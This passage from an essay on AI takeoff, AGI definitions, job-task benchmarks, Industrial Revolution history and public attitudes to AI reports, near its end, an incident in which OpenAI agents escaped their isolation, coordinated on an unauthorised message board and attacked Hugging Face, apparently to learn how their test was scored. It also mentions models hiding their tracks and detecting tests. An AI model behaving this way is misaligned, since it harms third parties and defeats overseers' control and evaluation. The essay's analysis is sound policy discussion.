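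According to Kokotajlo, Christiano's main reply is that AI products will take much less time to develop than earlier products did. Companies could use a new system profitably within months, before anyone built a substantially better one, so growth would accelerate before the most dangerous systems existed. Christiano also disputed the historical precedent. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argued that change was already speeding up by 1700, since population was growing faster than before. Kokotajlo agreed there that GDP in the most advanced countries would be a better guide than world GDP, because growth should accelerate in those countries first.

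The speed at which companies sell new AI models in 2026 partly supports Christiano. Most of Anthropic's revenue, for example, comes from models less than six months old. But companies can sell software quickly without doubling the output of an economy that also includes houses, hospitals and farms. Kokotajlo's modest claim, that growth is a poor indicator of when decisive events will occur, seems right. His stronger claim, that those events will probably come first, depends on AI systems becoming able to defeat human opposition, and GDP can't show how likely that is.

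The two positions also leave out the possibility that AI becomes very capable without speeding up economic growth. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* suggests that governments could stop AI from improving housing and medicine, so that people had very strong AI tools for years without becoming much richer. A commenter on Dourado's *Heretical thoughts on AI* similarly distinguished a slow takeoff with large economic effects from one without them. Under Christiano's definition, a long period of gradual AI improvement and ordinary growth would not count as a slow takeoff.

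### How definitions decide the answer

Suppose a company releases an AI that can do any job a person can do at a computer, for less than the person's wage. Because of laws and habits, it does only a tenth of that work, and the world economy keeps growing by 3% a year. Whether this system counts as advanced AI depends on the definition.

| Definition | What it depends on | Would this AI meet it? |
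|---|---|---|
| AGI is AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks | What the system can do | Yes |
| Transformative AI makes the world economy grow ten times as fast, if people use it wherever it is profitable | What would happen with full use | It depends on weak links |
| Transformative AI has arrived when world output first doubles in a year | What has happened | No |

The first definition comes from a report on takeoff speeds that Tom Davidson wrote for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. Because the definition says "could", an AI can meet it without doing any of the work. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a summary of the report, also measures takeoff by what AI is able to do. It counts the time from when AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could automate all of them. By this measure, takeoff could finish while output grew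 at its usual rate.

The second definition, by Ajeya Cotra, also allows for slow adoption, because it is based on what AI would do if everyone who could profit from it used it. But it requires growth ten times as fast, or about 30% a year. In Jones and Tonetti's model, replacing all cognitive labour raises output by less than 20% in total, so under their assumptions even full use of the imagined AI would not meet the definition. Kokotajlo mentions the third definition as a prominent alternative but thinks Cotra's is much better.

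OpenAI's 2018 definition requires AI to outperform people at "most economically valuable work", but what counts as that work can also change as AI improves. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in AI as Normal Technology that when AI takes over a task, the task becomes cheaper and people move to other work. If AI wrote all the world's contracts almost for free, contract writing would no longer be a large part of economically valuable work. By Baumol's logic, AI could keep taking over jobs without ever doing most of what people pay for. Davidson avoids this problem by weighting tasks according to their economic value in 2022.

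Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The first bomb's explosion proved that it worked, but they argue that nobody will know whether an AI system can automate most real work until people have tried to use it nearly everywhere. If AGI is defined by ability, a company can correctly announce it while a household correctly says that nothing has changed.

### Tidy tests and paid work

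Many ability-based definitions of AGI rely on benchmarks. For instance, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about when machines will match human intelligence uses exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science as the test. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such definitions encourage developers to improve test scores without making their systems more useful.

A good exam question is also easier to use than most paid work. It contains the information needed to answer it and has an answer that examiners can check. A wrong answer costs almost nothing. An office manager might instead have to find out what her client wants, locate a missing file and notice that two invoices disagree. She also has to do these things in sequence, so one mistake can spoil the result. If an AI agent gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes are independent and go uncorrected, it completes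 n steps correctly with probability

pⁿ.

An AI system that gets 95% of steps right completes a 20-step job correctly only 36% of the time. To complete 90% of such jobs, it needs to get about 99.5% of steps right. An improvement from 95% to 99.5% can turn a tool that needs constant checking into one a business can rely on, though it may look small on a benchmark.

Some researchers have therefore built tests from real jobs. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced GDPval, which covers 44 occupations in nine of the largest American industries. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compared the results without knowing which came from an AI. They rated the work of the best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human's in just under half of comparisons. OpenAI reported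 that this share was 71% for its GPT-5.2 that December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

The Remote Labor Index, released at about the same time as GDPval, gave a very different result. For the index, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for AI, collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay. The projects included architectural drawings, animations and video games, and half took the freelancer more than about 11 hours. Reviewers judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. In October 2025 the best AI agent succeeded on only 2.5% of projects.

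Both results can be right. GDPval gives the AI a clear brief and the necessary files, and most answers are documents, spreadsheets or slides. A freelance project may need several kinds of software and many files that have to fit together. A client can't use an animation whose main character changes shape halfway through, even if most of it looks good. The projects are also weighted towards design and media, where AI was weak in 2025, so the 2.5% figure does not estimate how much of all remote work AI could do.

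GDPval and the Remote Labor Index tested roughly the same generation of AI. Yet someone who saw only the early GDPval scores could have concluded that AI was close to matching professionals, while someone who saw only October's 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index could have thought it almost useless to them. The agents of late 2026 are far stronger, and neither result describes them.

Even a perfect score on either test would not show how much a job had changed. Neither test covers physical work or requires the AI to win a client's trust or accept responsibility for a mistake. Tests of unaided AI can also understate its value, because a designer may benefit from an animation that is 80% right if she can fix the rest in an hour.

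### Four indicators to follow

No single number can track the gap, but having one indicator for each part of it would make disputes about it easier to settle. The most useful indicators would be hard to raise just by training a model for a test, buying computers, or counting people who tried a chatbot once.

| What to measure | Indicator | Recent reading | In a long gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Share of whole freelance projects that AI completes to a client's standard | 2.5% in October 2025 | Rises towards 100% |
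| Use | Share of all working hours in which people use AI | 5.7% in mid-2025 | Rises slowly or stops well short of most work |
| Output | Average growth in output per hour over five years | 2.2% a year since late 2019 | Stays near 2% |
| Daily life | Growth in what an hour of median pay will buy | 1.0% for average pay in the year to the third quarter of 2026 | Stays near its usual rate |

The capability indicator would need new projects every year, because developers could train on the old ones. The share of working hours reflects how much people use AI as well as how many people use it. The five-year average for output smooths out revisions and booms, but it reacts slowly. If productivity growth jumped from 2% to 5%, the average would be only 2.6% after the first year.

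Median pay is a better measure of daily life than average pay, because a few very high earners can pull up the average. But statisticians have to adjust it for prices, so it has the problem Nordhaus found. It also leaves out unpaid work at home, so researchers would need the American Time Use Survey as well.

The order in which the indicators change would help distinguish a delay from partial reach or a lasting limit. If the gap is a delay, capability should rise first, then use, then output, and then what people can buy. Averages could hide partial reach, so researchers would need separate figures for office workers and carers, and for rich and poor countries. The evidence for a lasting limit would be strongest if people used AI for most of their working hours for ten or twenty years and output per hour still grew by only 2% a year.

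## How people experience a transition that spreads slowly

Most people who lived through the Industrial Revolution in Britain did not know it was happening. E. A. Wrigley writes in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* that the man in the street in the 1790s knew all about the revolution in France but "would have been astonished" to hear of one at home. Workers who had to compete with the new machines noticed much sooner. AI divides people in a similar way in 2026, although many people whose lives it has hardly changed already dislike it.

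### Why the leading economists missed it

Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo all thought that living standards could not keep rising for long. The supply of workers and capital could grow, but the supply of land was fixed, and nearly everything came from it. Wool needed pasture, and ironmakers needed woodland for charcoal. A growing country therefore had to farm poorer land or work its good land harder, and each extra worker or pound of investment produced less, so they expected growth to stop eventually. In 1817 Ricardo attributed this limit to "the laws of nature".

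Coal removed the limit that land set on growth, because it supplied heat, and later power, without using up fields or forests. In an article for the economics website VoxEU, Wrigley estimates that coal provided about a tenth of the energy used in England and Wales in the 1560s, half by the first decade of the eighteenth century, and 79% by the first decade of the nineteenth. Coal was therefore already the country's main source of energy when Ricardo argued that land must limit growth.

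He and the others were careful observers. Times Higher Education's review of Wrigley's book, *Britons who saw coal fuel nation's rise and rise*, credits Smith with understanding how much towns contributed to growth, and Malthus with seeing that famine depended on how income was distributed as well as on how much food there was. They reasoned well from centuries in which every period of growth had ended. Forecasters who expect AI to spread as slowly as earlier technologies also reason from history and could be wrong for a similar reason, though ignoring history would not give them better evidence.

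People living through the Industrial Revolution also had less change to notice than later generations imagined. The British Academy's *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* (2002), a summary of a lecture by Wrigley, reports that recent estimates of growth between 1760 and 1830 are much lower than older ones. An average worker whose earnings bought only about a tenth more in 1820 than in 1770 had little reason to think a new age had begun.

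### A revolution without a name

The term "industrial revolution" came to Britain from abroad. *Myth, history and the Industrial Revolution* (Coleman, 1989) found that French writers used "révolution industrielle" in the 1820s and 1830s, mostly as a comparison with France's political revolutions. Engels used the phrase in German in 1845 and argued that the industrial revolution had created a new working class. In English, the philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote in passing of "a complete industrial revolution" in 1848, then weakened this to "a sort of industrial revolution" in later editions. The phrase became established in Britain only after Arnold Toynbee's lectures on the subject were published in 1884, 115 years after Watt's steam engine patent.

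Coleman suggests that the words "industrial" and "revolution" did not go together in English, because "revolution" reminded people of violence in France and "industry" usually meant hard work. So the lack of a name is weak evidence that nobody saw the change.

Some people described the Industrial Revolution clearly while it was happening. *The Origins of the Idea of the Industrial Revolution* (Hardy, 2016) quotes the journalist William Combe, who wrote in 1789 that Richard Arkwright's spinning machine had foreshadowed "a considerable revolution in the manufactures of Great Britain". The magistrate Patrick Colquhoun wrote in 1814 that the speed of progress "exceeds all credibility". In 1822 the prime minister, Lord Liverpool, told Parliament that anyone who had left before 1792 and now came back would find the face of the country entirely altered.

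Berg and Hudson (1990), in *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution*, use testimony from the time against historians who judge the Industrial Revolution by its slow average growth. They argue that national accounts can miss new ways of organising work and the growing employment of women and children in manufacturing. They quote the factory owner and reformer Robert Owen, who wrote in 1820 that Britain's productive power had grown enormously but that working people could no longer afford the comforts their labour used to buy.

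Wrigley and his critics disagree less than they seem to, because people could notice the machines without foreseeing what they would lead to. Ricardo himself added a chapter on machinery to his book in 1821, conceding that machines could harm workers, but he did not expect ordinary people's living standards to go on rising for generations. Even Combe and Colquhoun were mostly describing cotton mills and steam engines, which few people outside certain districts worked with.

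### The people who noticed first

In 1675, weavers in Spitalfields, a poor district of London, spent four days breaking and burning new looms that reportedly let one man do the work of nearly twenty. Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* calls this the first major recorded case of machine-breaking in England. In 1791, a Wimbledon farmer named Patterson bought a threshing machine and offered to thresh his neighbours' grain too. Local labourers saw at once that their jobs were at risk and threatened revenge.

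The Luddites, the best-known machine-breakers, began smashing stocking frames in Nottinghamshire in 1811. By 1817 they had destroyed about a thousand, according to the textile history site Knitting Together. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent about 13,000 troops to restore order, according to the reference publisher EBSCO.

The stocking frame was more than two hundred years old when the Luddites began breaking it. Griffin explains that early Luddites mostly broke frames to press employers for better pay and conditions, and that striking miners had wrecked pumping engines for the same purpose, although nobody could have mined deep coal without them. In many villages, labourers had worked alongside threshing machines for decades before destroying them in 1830. The main outbreaks also came during slumps. A riot is therefore a poor guide to when workers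 first noticed a machine, since they might have resented it quietly for years and attacked it only when work ran short.

### The inside-outside gap

In January 2026 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, wrote that he had never seen "such a yawning inside/outside gap" in the use of AI. He said people in San Francisco were putting teams of AI agents in charge of their lives and consulting chatbots before every decision. In the *Crossed Wires* column for the South African newspaper Daily Maverick, Sidley attributes the remark to Casey Newton, Roose's co-host on the podcast Hard Fork, but Roose posted it under his own name.

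Sidley noticed a gap in familiarity with AI during an online discussion about Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had used without permission. One participant asked who Anthropic was and still didn't recognize the company when told that it made Claude. Sidley thinks the important divide is between people who treat AI as a better search engine and people who use it as a set of assistants for planning, writing and programming.

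Sidley expects this divide to last longer than the early internet's. People joined email because their friends used it, and banks and airlines gave customers more reasons to go online. But a person who uses AI to organise her paperwork does so in private, so her neighbours may never learn that it is possible. Surveys asking how much users would have to be paid to give up AI are consistent with this view, since a small minority valued it far more than the typical user did. Sidley also claims that skilled users' advantages compound, but this is only a conjecture. Employers could also close much of the gap by building the same assistants into software their staff already use.

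Newton has argued in his newsletter, Platformer, that workers should keep track of what the best models can and can't do. This may help them bargain at work in the short run, and may give them warning if AI eventually takes over their jobs. Programmers can already see new technology changing their work, as textile workers could in 1811. A nurse or a bus driver who uses AI only through a search box has much less evidence of what it can do.

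Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that his biggest surprise over three years was the "lack of public recognition" that AI's exponential progress was nearly at its end, by which he meant the point at which AI systems match the best human experts in most fields. He found it "absolutely wild" that people were still arguing about the same old political issues.

However, Amodei was talking about a forecast. He gave it a 90% chance of coming true within ten years, but he also runs a company that benefits if people believe it. Someone who declines to reorganise her politics around it has not necessarily overlooked anything. Some of the news had also spread well beyond San Francisco by late summer. While Lambert was in New England for his wedding, many people brought up the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but they did not know what to make of it.

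### Using AI, noticing it and wanting it

People may use AI without realizing it, be aware of it but not use it, or use it every day and wish it did not exist. The table gives polls on each of these cases. The Pew Research Center ran the two American surveys with stated sample sizes. The Canadian figures are from the pollster Angus Reid, as reported by Global News, and the figures on being left behind are from the communications firm Edelman, as reported by the Deccan Herald.

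| Subject | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Canadians, first half of 2026 | 41% used AI more than once a week, and 30% never did |
| Noticing | 5,410 US adults, August 2024 | 27% thought they interacted with AI at least several times a day |
| Feeling | 5,023 US adults, June 2025 | 50% were more concerned than excited about "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life", and 10% were more excited |
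| Expectation | Low-income Americans, report of January 2026 | Two-thirds said "people like me will be left behind" by generative AI |

Pew asked about a thousand AI experts how often people in the United States interact with AI, and 79% said at least several times a day. The experts were probably counting the AI inside spam filters, maps and film recommendations, which most people would not call AI. If they were right, many Americans used AI daily without noticing. The survey is two years old, and people who now talk to a chatbot every day almost certainly know they are using AI.

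Dislike does not keep people from using AI either. In the Canadian poll, 43% viewed AI negatively and 24% were critical of it. Only 30% never used AI, so at least 13% must have used it despite viewing it negatively. If the 24% are a separate group, as Global News implies by describing the total as a majority, then at least 37% used AI while holding a negative or critical view. The Deccan Herald describes a 78-year-old retired psychologist who feels that electronic devices partly control his life and fantasises about punching a young technology worker. Yet he had ChatGPT write a beautiful speech for his wife's birthday.

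Concern about AI doesn't always mean rejection. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI even if the technology then developed more slowly. Someone may hold that view because they expect AI to be useful and want it to be safe. In another poll, most people, including those hopeful about AI, said they would not pay extra to have it on their devices, which comes closer to showing that they don't want it.

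Small differences in wording can also create a false trend. Gallup separately measures how many American employees say their workplace has integrated AI and how many use AI themselves. The workplace figure was 38% at the end of 2025, about the same as three months earlier, and the Deccan Herald concluded from it that adoption had plateaued. The figure for employees' own use reached 52% by May 2026.

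William Quinn, who co-wrote a history of financial bubbles, told the newspaper that he could not remember a boom that met "such active hostility". He thinks people had hopes as well as fears about electricity, bicycles and cars. He may be right, though nobody polled the public about electricity in the 1880s, and enthusiasts probably left more written records than people who were merely uneasy.

### Credit and blame

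Lambert attributes this hostility to politics, arguing that people give AI no credit for benefits that reach them indirectly, but hear that it will take their jobs and can see a data centre from the road. Voters may therefore turn against the technology long before its larger benefits arrive. If governments respond by restricting it, those benefits come later still, and voters have even less reason to change their minds.

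He gives two further reasons for the backlash. Many people already distrusted large technology companies because of social media, and he thinks data centres would never have become such a central political issue if AI had arrived decades later. AI companies also describe their own products as dangerous and predict mass unemployment. When the television host Jimmy Fallon asked Bill Gates whether the world would still need humans, Gates answered, "Not for most things."

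At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned that AI would lose the "social permission" to use so much energy unless it improved people's lives. Demand from data centres is pushing up electricity prices for American households, according to the Deccan Herald, so families can see a cost of AI on their monthly bill.

The polls support only some of Lambert's argument. High-income Americans, who are more likely to use AI at work, were less likely than low-income ones to expect that people like them would be left behind, but nearly half still expected it. Many Canadians use AI and still think badly of it, so direct experience is not enough to win people over. Job losses have so far been too small to explain the fear of them. In Pew's 2024 survey, 64% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years. People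 seem to be reacting to predicted harms as much as visible ones, and some of those predictions come from AI companies. The best test of Lambert's main claim would be to ask people who had gained from AI indirectly whether they gave it any credit, but no poll listed here included that question.

A dispute in Tucson, Arizona, shows how people can react to the visible burdens of data centres. The developer Beale Infrastructure wanted to build a data-centre complex called Project Blue in the desert outside the city, and promised $3.6 billion of investment and about 180 permanent jobs. Residents objected to the water and electricity it would need and to the secrecy of the negotiations. In August 2025 the city council voted unanimously not to annex the site. Beale then pursued the project through the county, with a cooling system that would use much less water.

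This fits Lambert's account in that Tucson would supply the water and power while the data centre's customers could be anywhere. But residents of a desert city might have fought any factory that needed so much water, whatever they thought of AI. More obvious benefits from AI might not have changed their minds either, because a family in Tucson can use the same chatbot if the data centre is in another state. Lambert's argument therefore explains national opinion better than it explains local planning disputes, where a developer can do more to reduce opposition by using less water or paying for its own power supply.

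### Time to adapt

Narayanan and Kapoor see a slow spread as an advantage, because courts, schools, regulators and companies can learn from early failures while these are still small. How much this helps depends on how many people use a faulty system before somebody finds the fault:

expected harm = number of uses × chance of an error × harm from each error

Suppose an AI system that writes prescriptions makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 100,000. If one region tries it first and doctors there issue a million prescriptions before anyone corrects the problem, about ten patients are at risk. If a whole country starts at once and doctors issue a billion, about 10,000 patients are at risk.

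Driverless taxis gave regulators this kind of opportunity. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permit that month, and the company recalled 950 cars to correct the software. If most Americans had already depended on such cars, the same fault could have injured many more people, and regulators would have found it much harder to suspend the service.

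Institutions don't always use the time that slow diffusion gives them. The Manchester doctor Thomas Percival campaigned for better conditions in cotton mills in 1796, and Parliament passed the first Factory Act in 1802. But it did not appoint professional inspectors to enforce factory law until the Act of 1833, when a child who had entered a mill in 1802 would have been nearly forty. Hardy lists five more Factory Acts between 1819 and 1850 and another in 1853, so reform took most of the Industrial Revolution even though the mills had spread gradually.

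Narayanan and Kapoor recommend making society more resilient, meaning better able to prevent, limit and recover from harm, whatever its source. For example, a hospital that keeps offline copies of its records can recover from an attack by a criminal or an AI agent without having to predict which will come first, or when.

### Danger before wide use

Slow spread protects people only from harms that grow with use. A single very capable system can do serious damage while most households have no AI agent, especially if its developer uses it internally before release. If daily life seems unchanged, voters and officials may also assume they have more time than they do.

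The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had thought were isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test they were taking would be scored.

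No family or firm had to adopt anything for the agents to do this damage, and surveys of business use would have looked the same if the damage had been far worse. The number of users is therefore a poor guide to how urgent safety rules are. Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurance about slow spread covers neither this kind of failure nor deliberate misuse.

The breach also gave people a chance to learn from a limited failure, as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, and outside investigators could examine what the agents had done. But OpenAI took a week to recognise its own agents' attack. A system that hid its tracks better might have gone undetected for longer, and the first serious failure may not be small.

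Governments therefore have to decide when to act without knowing how much time they have. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that policies adopted too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. Britain acted too early with its Locomotive Act of 1865, which required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle and limited speeds to four miles an hour. Parliament wrote the law for heavy steam engines, but it still hampered the first motor cars thirty years later. The long delay in appointing factory inspectors is an example of acting too late.

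A government could reduce both risks by passing a rule now that takes effect only when an AI system shows a particular ability in testing. For example, it could require outside supervision of any model that can break into well-protected computers on its own, even if only the model's developer uses it. Such a rule depends on honest and accurate tests, which are harder to run if a model can tell that it is being tested.
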